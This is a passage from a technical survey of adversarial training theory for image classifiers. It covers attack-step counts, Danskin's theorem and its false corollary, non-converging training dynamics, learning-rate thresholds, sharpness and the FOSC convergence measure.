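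Requiring attacks to be effective also weakens the guarantee. Moving an input by ε changes the output by at most ε‖W‖. If λ is 1/2 or less, an effective attack must bring the margin to −ε‖W‖ or below, which is possible only if the network did not classify the unperturbed input correctly. For units with such λ, the theorem therefore bounds only mistakes on unperturbed inputs. With λ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.1, it can also count inputs with clean margins of up to 0.08‖W‖. At λ = 1 the network is linear and the theorem covers every adversarial example. Mianjy and Arora show that shrinking the output weights can make β arbitrarily small, but this shrinks every margin in proportion.

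Ordinary ReLU units have λ = 0, which makes the bound on the number of updates infinite. Mianjy and Arora also acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for data of this kind.

### Very wide networks

Earlier proofs allow more complicated data, but they leave the attack's convergence out. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied deep ReLU networks so wide that training hardly moves the weights from their random starting values. Such a network is nearly linear in its weights. Each update then resembles a round of online learning, where an opponent picks a nearly convex loss function and the learner takes a gradient step on it. Standard results for that problem imply that, after enough updates,

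lowest loss under the attack used ≤ lowest worst-case loss near the starting weights + a small error.

The left side involves only the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues allow this attack to be any rule that maps an input to a point within the perturbation budget, including the rule that returns the input unchanged. With that rule, the theorem guarantees only a low ordinary training loss. A stronger attack gives a stronger guarantee, but the proof does not measure how strong K steps of PGD are. Gao and colleagues list protection against other attacks as an open question.

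The required widths are also far larger than those used in practice. For deep networks, the width grows with the inverse seventh power of the error, so halving the error requires a network 128 times as wide. That result also depends on a robust network existing near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues derive an explicit width bound for this using squared ReLU units, but it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces the exponential to a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks, provided that the training inputs are far apart relative to the attack budget. Its final guarantee still covers only the loss under the attack used in training.

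### Attacks can slow down during training

In Theorem 3.2, the largest allowed attack step is 1/‖W‖², so the number of steps needed grows with the squared size of the weights. In the numerical case above, a target of q = 0.01 takes 8 attack steps when ‖W‖ = 1 and 800 when ‖W‖ = 10. Mianjy and Arora prove that each update adds at most three times the trainer's step size to ‖W‖². For inputs of length at most 1, ‖W‖² can therefore reach about 249 after 100 updates, at which point each attack would need almost 2,000 steps. Their bound on the total computation rises with 1/q⁵ when it allows for this growth, and with 1/q³ when the size of the weights is fixed.

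Weights may grow much more slowly than this worst case. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that the weights of a linear classifier trained against exact attacks on robustly separable data grow at least logarithmically with the number of updates. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) find in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that growth is logarithmic for a two-neuron ReLU network under ordinary training. If ‖W‖ grows logarithmically, going from 100 updates to 10,000 multiplies the required attack steps by 4, compared with about 100 under the worst-case bound.

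The slowdown is partly because the theorem covers gradient steps rather than signed steps. Multiplying all the hidden weights by ten changes none of this network's decisions, but it makes the largest allowed gradient step ten times shorter. Signed steps keep their length.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, give another reason to expect slower attacks later in training. They analysed PGD against a two-layer network with smooth units, a squared loss and random initial weights. If the network is wide enough and the budget and step size α are small enough, PGD very probably gets within a distance proportional to √α of a local maximum, in a number of steps proportional to 1/α². Halving that distance can therefore take 16 times as many steps. If the budget is sufficiently small, the loss has only one local maximum on the boundary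 of the allowed perturbations, and PGD reaches the global maximum.

Deng and colleagues' proof relies on the network's prediction being wrong by at least some fixed amount for every perturbation within the budget, which is plausible before training. As the network learns to fit the perturbed data, the squared loss and its input gradient both approach zero, so they expect attacks to slow down. They observed this with a convolutional network on MNIST. After a few passes through the data, PGD could still easily increase the loss from the worst starting points, but after many passes this became much harder. The reflected loss avoids this cause of slowing because its gradient stays large where the network is correct with high confidence.

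### Experiments with the reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora trained small ReLU networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Euclidean PGD on the logistic loss produced an error of 0.3% against an ordinarily trained network, while the same attack on the reflected loss produced 25.6%. The network appeared robust to the first attack because the attack's gradients were tiny. Signed attacks gave identical errors with both losses, as expected from the gradient formulas.

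The weak attack was still useful for training. Networks trained with Euclidean PGD on the logistic loss had 3.4% error under the reflected attack, compared with 0.8% for those trained on the reflected loss. So most of the gain over ordinary training did not require a strong attack, and Mianjy and Arora conclude that training can succeed without one.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the researchers had to choose a wrong class for the reflected loss to favour, and chose the most likely one. They trained a deep residual network for 20 passes through the data with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested it with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

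| Attack steps in training | Robust accuracy, usual loss | Robust accuracy, reflected loss | Clean accuracy, usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 34.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 48.9% | 48.8% | 78.4% |
| 32 | 48.9% | 48.8% | 77.9% |

The choice of loss made almost no difference. More steps helped up to 16, but doubling to 32 added nothing. When the training budget was 16/255 and the test budget was 8/255, going from 16 to 32 steps lowered robust accuracy from 48.7% to 45.3% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 58.5%. If the step size was the same in all these runs, the shortest attacks may have done badly because they could not reach the edge of the budget.

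Targeting the most likely wrong class can also miss adversarial examples. Mianjy and Arora give a linear classifier with scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the input (1, 0), which belongs to the first class. The second class is the runner-up, but within a Euclidean budget of 0.3 its score cannot exceed the first's. The third class has the lowest score, but moving the input to (1, 0.3) raises that score to 3 and changes the prediction.

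### Separate objectives for attack and trainer

With three or more classes, the perturbation that maximizes the usual loss can also fail to cause a classification error when another allowed perturbation would. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) use a linear classifier with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has scores (1, 0, 0). Within a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the cross-entropy loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is about 0.97, but the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still right. At about (0.57, −0.43), the loss is only 0.92, but the scores are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier is wrong. An attack that finds the exact maximum of the usual loss therefore misses this adversarial example, and more steps would not help.

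Robey and colleagues conclude that the attack should maximise the classification error itself, while the trainer minimises an upper bound on it. These separate objectives make the game non-zero-sum, unlike ordinary adversarial training, where the trainer loses whatever the attack gains. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, giving the attacking and defending models separate rewards.

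Robey and colleagues define the negative margin of a wrong class as its score minus the true class's score, so a positive value means the network misclassifies the input. If the largest negative margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. Otherwise, none exists. Their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), searches for that maximum.

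1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Take gradient steps that raise each class's negative margin, projecting back into the budget after every step.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest negative margin.

The model is then trained as usual on the cross-entropy loss at that perturbation. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. "Best" is the network that did best on held-out data during training, and "last" is the network at the end of training.

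| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Going from 5 to 10 BETA steps added 2.9 points of robust accuracy, and going from 10 to 20 added about 1 point, while clean accuracy fell both times. At 10 steps, the best BETA network was no more robust than the best PGD network, even though each BETA step on CIFAR-10 computes a gradient for each of the nine wrong classes. These extra gradients make it hard to tell whether the new objective alone explains the 20-step result.

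When used to test trained models, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, on nine leading robust classifiers. It ran about five times faster on average. A version of APGD that also targets individual classes did as well or slightly better on all nine, so the advantage is not specific to BETA. BETA's guarantee assumes that the search finds the largest negative margin, but Robey and colleagues do not prove that gradient steps find it on a neural network.

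BETA's clearest advantage in training was that its final network was almost as robust as its best one. Accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.91% for the best PGD-trained network to 39.45% for the final one, but only from 45.22% to 45.00% with 10-step BETA. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting, the gradual fall in robust test accuracy, to the mismatch between the usual loss and the classification error. Mianjy and Arora's CIFAR-10 runs were too short to test this explanation, because they ended after 20 passes through the data and the PGD-trained network began to lose accuracy only after the hundredth.

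## Four cases where an exact attack does not make training stable

Strong concavity gives the attack a single maximum, which keeps the worst-case loss smooth in the parameters. Without it, several perturbations can tie for the highest loss. An attack that returns any one of them has solved the inner maximisation exactly, but a training update based on that perturbation may still raise the worst-case loss.

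### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of one input can cause. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the rate at which φ changes as the parameters start to move in a direction d:

rate of change of φ along d = max over worst perturbations δ of [ d · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is over all perturbations that attain the highest loss. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is continuous in both the parameters and the perturbation. If only one perturbation attains the highest loss, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the parameter gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The trainer can then treat the perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient.

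Researchers often leave out the theorem's condition that the worst perturbation is unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents the theorem as a plain equality between gradients and warns only that practical attacks are inexact. Mądry and colleagues drew the corollary that, in the general case, any nonzero gradient at a worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers φ.

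In the university lectures *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2023) marks this corollary as proven wrong and gives a counterexample. Let θ be a single number, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so δ = 1 is one of the maximizers. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, and stepping against it makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss.

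The corollary fails because the theorem gives one-sided rates of change. If g is the gradient at one of the worst perturbations, moving along g raises φ at a rate of at least ‖g‖². If φ were smooth, moving the opposite way would lower it at the same rate. But φ can have a kink, where it may rise in both directions.

No step could have helped at θ = 0, because |θ| is already at its minimum there. The corollary can also fail where a better step exists. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that stepping against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradients of their losses with respect to the parameters are (1, 1) and (−2, 0.5). The table gives the initial change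 in each loss, per unit of step size, when the trainer steps against various vectors.

| Vector stepped against | Loss at first perturbation | Loss at second perturbation | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient, (1, 1) | −2.00 | +1.50 | +1.50 |
| Second gradient, (−2, 0.5) | +1.50 | −4.25 | +1.50 |
| Average, (−0.5, 0.75) | −0.25 | −1.38 | −0.25 |
| Shortest vector, (−0.14, 0.81) | −0.68 | −0.68 | −0.68 |

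A descent step along the gradient at either perturbation lowers the loss there and raises it at the other. A smaller step reduces the rise but does not eliminate it. If the loss is linear or curves upward in the parameters, a step of any length raises the worst-case loss.

Stepping against the average of the two gradients lowers both losses here, but not in general. If the second gradient were twice as long, (−4, 1), the average would be (−1.5, 1), and stepping against it would raise the loss at the first perturbation. The last row gives the shortest vector on the line segment between the two gradients. Stepping against that vector lowers both losses equally fast.

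Mądry and colleagues also make a weaker claim, which is still true, that a step against the gradient lowers the loss at the adversarial example used to compute that gradient. In the worked case, the loss there falls by 2 per unit of step size, while a different perturbation becomes the one with the highest loss.

Exact ties are unusual, but a near-tie has the same effect when the step is long enough. Suppose the first perturbation has a loss of 1.00 and the second 0.99. A step of size η against the first perturbation's gradient changes these losses to about 1 − 2η and 0.99 + 1.5η. Any η above roughly 0.007 therefore raises the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation was unique and its gradient gave a descent direction.

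Near-ties seem to be common in image classifiers. In a talk on the paper by Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed that attacks on the same image from different starting points ended at perturbations some distance apart, with similar losses. This result does not show how often the gradients at those perturbations conflict. Two gradients with a positive inner product do not conflict, because a short step against either one lowers both losses.

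An inexact attack can cause a different failure. Liang and colleagues explain that networks with non-smooth activations need a more general form of the theorem, and that even this form requires at least one optimal perturbation. If the perturbation is suboptimal, the parameter gradient may be zero even when φ is far from its minimum. In the example with loss θδ, training would stay stuck at θ = 3, where the worst-case loss is 3, if the attack returned δ = 0. A better attack would fix this problem, but improving a single attack cannot resolve a tie.

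### Training on several worst perturbations

Latorre and colleagues propose an update that they call Danskin's descent direction (DDi), which uses several perturbations at once.

1. Run the attack several times to collect a set of perturbations with high loss.
2. Compute the parameter gradient at each.
3. Find the shortest vector that any weighted average of these gradients can produce, using non-negative weights that add up to 1.
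4. Step against that vector.

If g is the shortest vector, its inner product with every gradient in the set is at least ‖g‖², so a short step against g lowers the loss at every collected perturbation unless g is zero. In that case, no direction lowers all these losses at a positive rate, as at θ = 0 in the one-parameter example. A step against g may not lower the loss at a worst perturbation that the attacks missed, and each update requires several attacks instead of one.

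*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD and increased robustness faster early in training. The early gain was for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over the current batch.

Both restrictions help the theory apply, because ReLU units violate its requirement for continuous gradients, and batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the other images in its batch. Cevher also describes an experiment that restored batch normalisation, ReLU units and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

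Latorre and colleagues concede that PGD training still performs better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher says the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

One reason it might not matter is that an update can raise the loss and still bring the parameters closer to the best solution. Suppose the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier, and let θ* minimise φ. After a step of size η against the gradient g at any worst perturbation, the squared distance to θ* changes by at most

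−2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ*)) + η²‖g‖².

For small enough η, this is negative whenever φ(θ) is above its minimum, whether or not there are ties. Neural network losses are not convex, so for them the argument only suggests why training might tolerate bad steps.

A later test of DDi on text found little lasting robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained language models to classify film reviews. Under four attacks that alter the text, an ordinarily trained model kept 18% to 31% accuracy, and a DDi-trained model kept 39% to 67%.

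The DDi model was so overconfident that its output probabilities barely moved when the attack changed a word, so the search had little to guide it. The researchers scaled the model's scores to give more moderate probabilities, ran the attacks on the scaled model, and tested the original model on the resulting examples. Its accuracy fell to between 18% and 32%, close to the ordinary model's.

An ordinarily trained model with normalised gradients showed a similar false gain, so the cause may be how the researchers implemented training rather than the choice of descent direction. Either way, the result is not evidence that fixing the direction makes text classifiers more robust.

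### A game in which exact best responses never settle

For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, a tie occurs at the kink where a weight crosses zero. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where training keeps jumping across this point.

The task is to predict a label y of +1 or −1 from features that are independent given the label. Feature i has mean yμᵢ. Training minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) plus a weight penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attack can then move its mean to zero or past it.

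The attacker and the classifier take turns. The attacker finds the exact worst perturbation for the current weights, which for a linear model is −yε·sign(w). The classifier then finds the weights that minimise the loss on the perturbed data, with those perturbations held fixed.

Training can cycle even with a single non-robust feature, for example when μ = 0.01, the attack budget is 0.02 and λ = 1. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack shifts its average for the positive class to 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. The feature is now correlated with the wrong label, so the best weight for the shifted data is −0.01. Against this negative weight, the attack shifts the feature the other way, which makes the average 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 and the best weight 0.03. The next attack returns the average to −0.01, so the weight alternates between −0.01 and 0.03 forever.

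Balcan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for every non-robust feature. If its weight is positive after one round, it is zero or negative after the next, and vice versa. The squared change in the weights between rounds is therefore at least the sum of the squared non-robust weights.

That sum could still shrink to zero if the classifier stopped using non-robust features. To rule this out, they consider data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many non-robust ones, each with μ below half the budget. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty λ is large enough, the classifier keeps a fixed share of its squared weight on them, and its total weight does not shrink to zero. Training then never converges, even though the attack is exact in every round.

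The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. At equilibrium, the attacker moves each robust feature by the full budget but each non-robust feature only far enough to make its average zero, which in the example is 0.01, or half the budget. The non-robust feature then carries no information about the label on average, so the classifier gives it a weight of zero. Moving it further would not raise the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change either.

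Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to non-robust features. With zero weight on a feature, every allowed perturbation of it produces the same loss, but for most of these perturbations the classifier could lower its loss by changing the weight. The equilibrium attack uses a perturbation for which no change would lower the loss. An attack that always uses its full budget can't settle at this equilibrium.

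### Best responses and gradient steps

Ordinary adversarial training takes one small gradient step after each attack instead of finding the best weights for the perturbed data. In the one-feature example, the perturbed average m is −0.01 or 0.03, and a gradient step of size η changes the weight from w to

(1 − η)w + ηm.

A full best response is a step of size 1, which moves the weight straight to m. With a step of 0.1, the weight moves gradually towards zero and then oscillates between −0.001 and 0.003. A step of 0.01 makes this range ten times narrower again. The oscillation remains, but small steps shrink it because training recomputes the attack before the weight can move far past zero.

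The trainer can also avoid the loop by putting the closed-form attack into the loss before minimising it. In the example, the objective becomes

1 − 0.01w + 0.02|w| + w²/2.

The term 0.02|w| is the damage the attack does at whatever weight w the trainer chooses. It exceeds the feature's benefit of 0.01w, so the objective rises on both sides of zero and its minimum is at w = 0. Balcan and colleagues prove that the minimiser of this substituted objective gives zero weight to every non-robust feature in their game.

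Away from zero, one gradient step on the substituted objective is the same as one gradient step at the attacked input. The two methods differ only when the trainer takes further steps without recomputing the attack. This fits the experiments of Balcan and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 0s from 1s with a budget of 64/255. With one gradient step per attack, the two methods reached similar robust accuracy. The alternating method's robust accuracy fell by 10% with a second step and by almost 20% with a third, while the substituted method's rose slightly as the number of steps grew.

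Their main experiment used five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with the substituted method and about 20% with the alternating method. On artificial data with 2,000 features, the alternating method classified every clean input correctly but had zero robust accuracy. The substituted method had 70% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy, which matches the probability that the robust feature agreed with the label.

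More attack steps cannot help in this game, because the attack is already exact. The instability comes from training too long on perturbations that were the worst case for an earlier version of the model. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that practical training with PGD and gradient steps may not find either player's best response. Neural networks also have no closed-form attack, and Balcan and colleagues leave that case to future work. The game is most relevant to training that reuses one set of adversarial examples for many updates.

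### Loss that keeps rising under a constant step size

Feng and Paudice prove that the worst-case loss can rise infinitely often even when the trainer takes only one gradient step per attack. Their proof covers logistic regression, a linear classifier with the logistic loss, under exact ℓ∞ attacks. Because the attack is exact and every update uses the full dataset, neither a weak attack nor random sampling can cause the rises. As in the earlier linear example, the attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁.

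Feng and Paudice assume that some linear classifier gets every example right under every allowed perturbation. Their Theorem 4.2 fixes a budget ε below 2 and a deadline of T updates, with T > 64/ε. It then gives a dataset on which two things hold for every constant step size η:

- the loss after T updates is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε
- the loss increases infinitely often if training continues forever.

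The dataset is a single example with label +1. Its first coordinate is 2, and each of its other 16T⁴ coordinates is 1/(4T²). The first coordinate is larger than the budget and is enough to classify the example robustly. Each of the others is far smaller than the budget, so the best robust classifier gives them no weight.

A smaller version shows the mechanism. The first coordinate is 2, the next 100 are each 0.1, ε = 1, η = 1, and all weights start at zero. By symmetry, the weights on the 100 small coordinates stay equal to each other.

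| Updates | First weight | Each small weight | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.050 | −3.5 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 1.97 | −0.824 | −88.6 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 0.276 | −21.9 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 3.97 | −0.624 | −64.6 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 0.476 | −37.9 | 37.9 |
| 10 | 9.97 | −0.024 | 7.4 | 0.0006 |

The first update gives each small coordinate a slightly positive weight. The attack then shifts those coordinates from 0.1 to −0.9, and the next update pushes their weights well below zero. The attack reverses, the coordinates become 1.1, and the weights jump back up. Each weight is modest, but the attack shifts all 100 coordinates at once, and the combined damage outweighs the steady progress of the first weight.

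At the tenth update, the small weights happen to land close to zero. The margin becomes positive, and the gradient of the logistic loss almost vanishes. After that the weights move very slowly, but they still cross zero, so the loss occasionally rises, by smaller and smaller amounts.

The theorem's lower bound holds for every step size η. In T updates, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the worst-case margin. If η is 1/(4T) or less, the margin is at most 1, so the loss is at least 0.31. If η is large, the small coordinates subtract at least ηεT²/2 from the margin. For ε = 1 and T = 100, the first coordinate adds at most 400η, while the small coordinates subtract at least 5,000η.

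Feng and Paudice point out that the loss increases even between points where it is differentiable. At such a point, the worst perturbation is unique and the gradient gives a descent direction. The update still increases the loss because it moves some weights across zero, where the worst perturbation changes.

By contrast, Feng and Paudice restate an earlier result that, for logistic regression without an attack on separable data, the loss may rise at first but falls at every update after some point. A suitably large step size can even speed up this decline from roughly 1/T to 1/T².

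### Why the direction still converges

Another theorem by Feng and Paudice shows that training eventually succeeds. For any robustly separable dataset and any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin relative to the length of the weights. The loss approaches zero at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of updates, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the dataset.

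The theorems are compatible because the dataset in Theorem 4.2 depends on the deadline. The loss eventually becomes small on any one dataset, but for every deadline there is some dataset on which it is not yet small. The later increases in the loss are also too small to prevent convergence.

The direction of the weights converges because the part along the best direction grows at least like log t, while the rest grows no faster than log log t. In the small example, the best direction uses only the first coordinate, and the angle between it and the weights falls from about 77° after two updates to 1.4° after ten.

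In general, the distance between the current direction and the best one shrinks slowly, like log log t / log t after t updates. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million updates and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice give a two-example dataset where the distance shrinks no faster than this.

The dataset in Theorem 4.2 is an extreme case. With ε = 1, the shortest deadline the theorem covers is 65 updates, which requires about 286 million small coordinates, compared with the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The mechanism could still occur in networks, since their worst perturbations can also jump when the parameters change slightly, but the theorem does not show how large the effect would be.

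### A learning rate that has to shrink

Random sampling is another source of instability, even when the worst perturbation does not jump. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives the exact course of training for high-dimensional linear models. The data are Gaussian, every update uses a fresh example, and the attack exactly maximizes the loss under a Euclidean budget ε.

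In least squares, the model predicts a number and the loss is half the squared error. If the error on a clean input is r, the worst perturbation increases its size to |r| + ε‖w‖. When r = 0, the two directions of attack give the same loss, so Danskin's theorem gives no single gradient there. It also fails at w = 0. Sabelli's analysis covers training until it first reaches a point where the theorem does not apply.

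Sabelli defines the stability threshold as the largest learning rate at which the squared distance to the best robust weights still decreases. In an update with learning rate γ, the average gradient reduces this squared distance in proportion to γ, while the randomness from using a single example increases it in proportion to γ². The two effects cancel at the threshold.

In ordinary least squares without label noise, the model predicts every example perfectly at the solution, so the pull and the randomness vanish together there. The threshold is the constant 2d/Tr(K), where d is the number of inputs and Tr(K) is the sum of their variances. Under attack, every example still has an error of at least ε‖w‖ at the solution, so the randomness remains when the pull vanishes, and the threshold falls to zero.

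For instance, suppose every input has variance 1, the true weights have length 1 and the budget is 0.5. At this budget, the best robust weights equal the true ones. If the current weights point in the right direction but are too long, Sabelli's formula gives these thresholds.

| Distance from the solution | Threshold without an attack | Threshold with an exact attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
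| 0.1 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.051 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.0052 |

Close to the solution, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the remaining distance, so Sabelli concludes that no constant rate guarantees steady progress all the way. A learning rate of half the threshold gives the fastest approach, but computing it requires knowing the solution in advance.

Training above the threshold does not have to diverge. Sabelli shows that if the ratio of the weights' length to the typical clean error settles, the weights settle too, at the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem with a penalty on large weights. The learning rate affects the size of the penalty, and as it approaches zero, the weights approach the best robust solution. The ratio did settle in the simulations.

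The exact formulas depend on linear predictions and Gaussian inputs, but the cause of the shrinking threshold is more general. If a network cannot fit every attacked example, single-example gradients remain large even where their average is zero. A more exact attack does not remove this gradient noise, but a lower learning rate reduces its effect.

### Curvature in neural networks

Measurements on neural networks seem to suggest the opposite. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Along a direction with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so lower sharpness should make training more stable.

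In ordinary training on the full dataset, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 using a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended far below 2/η. They saw this with both ℓ∞ and Euclidean attacks.

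The attack changes the training data at every update, and this change alone might affect sharpness. To check this, Feng and Paudice trained a convolutional network with small random perturbations in place of adversarial ones. Its sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so the change in data alone does not explain the decline.

They also analysed a model with two parameters, a and b, whose loss depends on the product ab and is lowest when the product is zero. Without an attack, training can stop at a = 0 with b large, where the sharpness is close to 2/η. When an attack can shift a by up to ε, it can make the product non-zero whenever b is non-zero, so the only minima are at b = 0. Training then ends with a sharpness of the order of η + ε². With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 0.02, compared with about 200 without the attack.

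However, low sharpness does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls. Feng and Paudice measure sharpness with the adversarial examples held fixed, which leaves out any change in the worst perturbation as the parameters move. In the logistic example with 100 small coordinates, this sharpness is less than 0.0000001 after three updates, while 2/η is 2. The next update reverses the signs of the small weights, and the attack reverses with them, so the worst-case loss nearly triples, from 21.9 to 64.6.

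The network experiments also used full-dataset updates and a squared-error loss, whereas image classifiers usually train on random batches with cross-entropy. The experiments show that adversarial training can move a network into flatter regions of the fixed-example loss, but they did not measure how often the worst perturbation jumps between updates.

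## Image classifiers: when the attack stops raising the loss

No theorem gives the number of attack steps that a deep image classifier requires, so researchers freeze a trained network, run PGD against it and record the loss after every step. Mądry and colleagues did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with and without adversarial training, attacking each image from 20 random points within the perturbation budget. The loss rose fairly steadily and flattened after a small number of steps. Curves from different starting points stayed close together, especially on CIFAR-10. The final loss was much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

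*Geometry Is Not Robustness* found a similar pattern for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets tested.

### Many separate peaks of similar height

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a flat loss curve means that each run is stuck at its own poor peak. They restarted the attack 100,000 times and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

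The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angle between any two was close to 90°. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was convex and lower by a constant factor in the middle than at the ends. Even in the middle, it was considerably higher than at a random perturbation.

An example of a one-pixel loss with this shape is 1 + 0.5δ + δ², where δ ranges from −1 to 1. The loss is 1.5 at δ = −1 and 2.5 at δ = 1, with a minimum of about 0.94 at δ = −0.25. An attack that starts well to the left of the minimum climbs to δ = −1 and stays there, even with more steps. About 37.5% of random starts fall to the left of the minimum, so five independent starts would all miss the higher peak at δ = 1 only 0.7% of the time.

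On the real images, the peaks had nearly equal heights, so attack runs that reached different peaks ended with nearly the same loss. Which peak a run reaches can still affect training, because a training step that lowers the loss at one peak may raise it at another.

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying on the loss gradient will find much higher peaks than PGD does. But the restarts cannot rule out isolated higher peaks. If 100,000 random starts never lead to a higher peak, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 starting points would. In thousands of dimensions, even a wide region can contain a far smaller share of the starting points than that. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a box covering 99% of each number's allowed range would contain only about 4 in 100 trillion starting points.

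Later attacks give some idea of how much PGD missed. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack a robust MNIST network. One run of 100-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts of 100 steps each reduced it to 89.62%. The best attack on the leaderboard, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. So at least 162 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples that PGD did not find in 5,000 steps.

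### Measuring convergence with FOSC

The loss at the plateau is a poor measure of convergence because its highest possible value differs from image to image. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) of Wang and colleagues instead estimates how much more the attack could raise the loss. If g is the input gradient at the current perturbation δ, then moving to another allowed perturbation δ′ raises the loss, to first order, by δ′·g − δ·g. The largest possible value of δ′·g is ε‖g‖₁, so FOSC is ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g, the largest first-order increase still available.

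For example, with two pixels, a budget of 0.1, a current perturbation of (0.1, 0.05) and a gradient of (4, −2), the first term is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the second is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so FOSC is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The first pixel contributes nothing because it is already at the limit in the direction that raises the loss. The second pixel should be at −0.1, which is 0.15 away, and moving it there would raise the loss by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 at the current slope.

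Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with 10-step PGD, then ran the same attack on the test images. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher average loss, and both relationships were roughly linear. For 20 randomly chosen images, FOSC fell towards zero as the attack ran, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. But the groups contain different images, so part of the correlation may exist because PGD converges faster on images that are easy to fool.

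FOSC can be zero even when the attack has not found the highest loss within the budget. In the one-pixel example, FOSC is zero at both ends, although the loss is 1.5 at one and 2.5 at the other. If the loss were concave, FOSC would be an upper limit on how much further the attack could raise it. If the loss is convex across the whole budget, as it is for a ReLU network when the budget lies within one linear region, FOSC is a lower limit instead.

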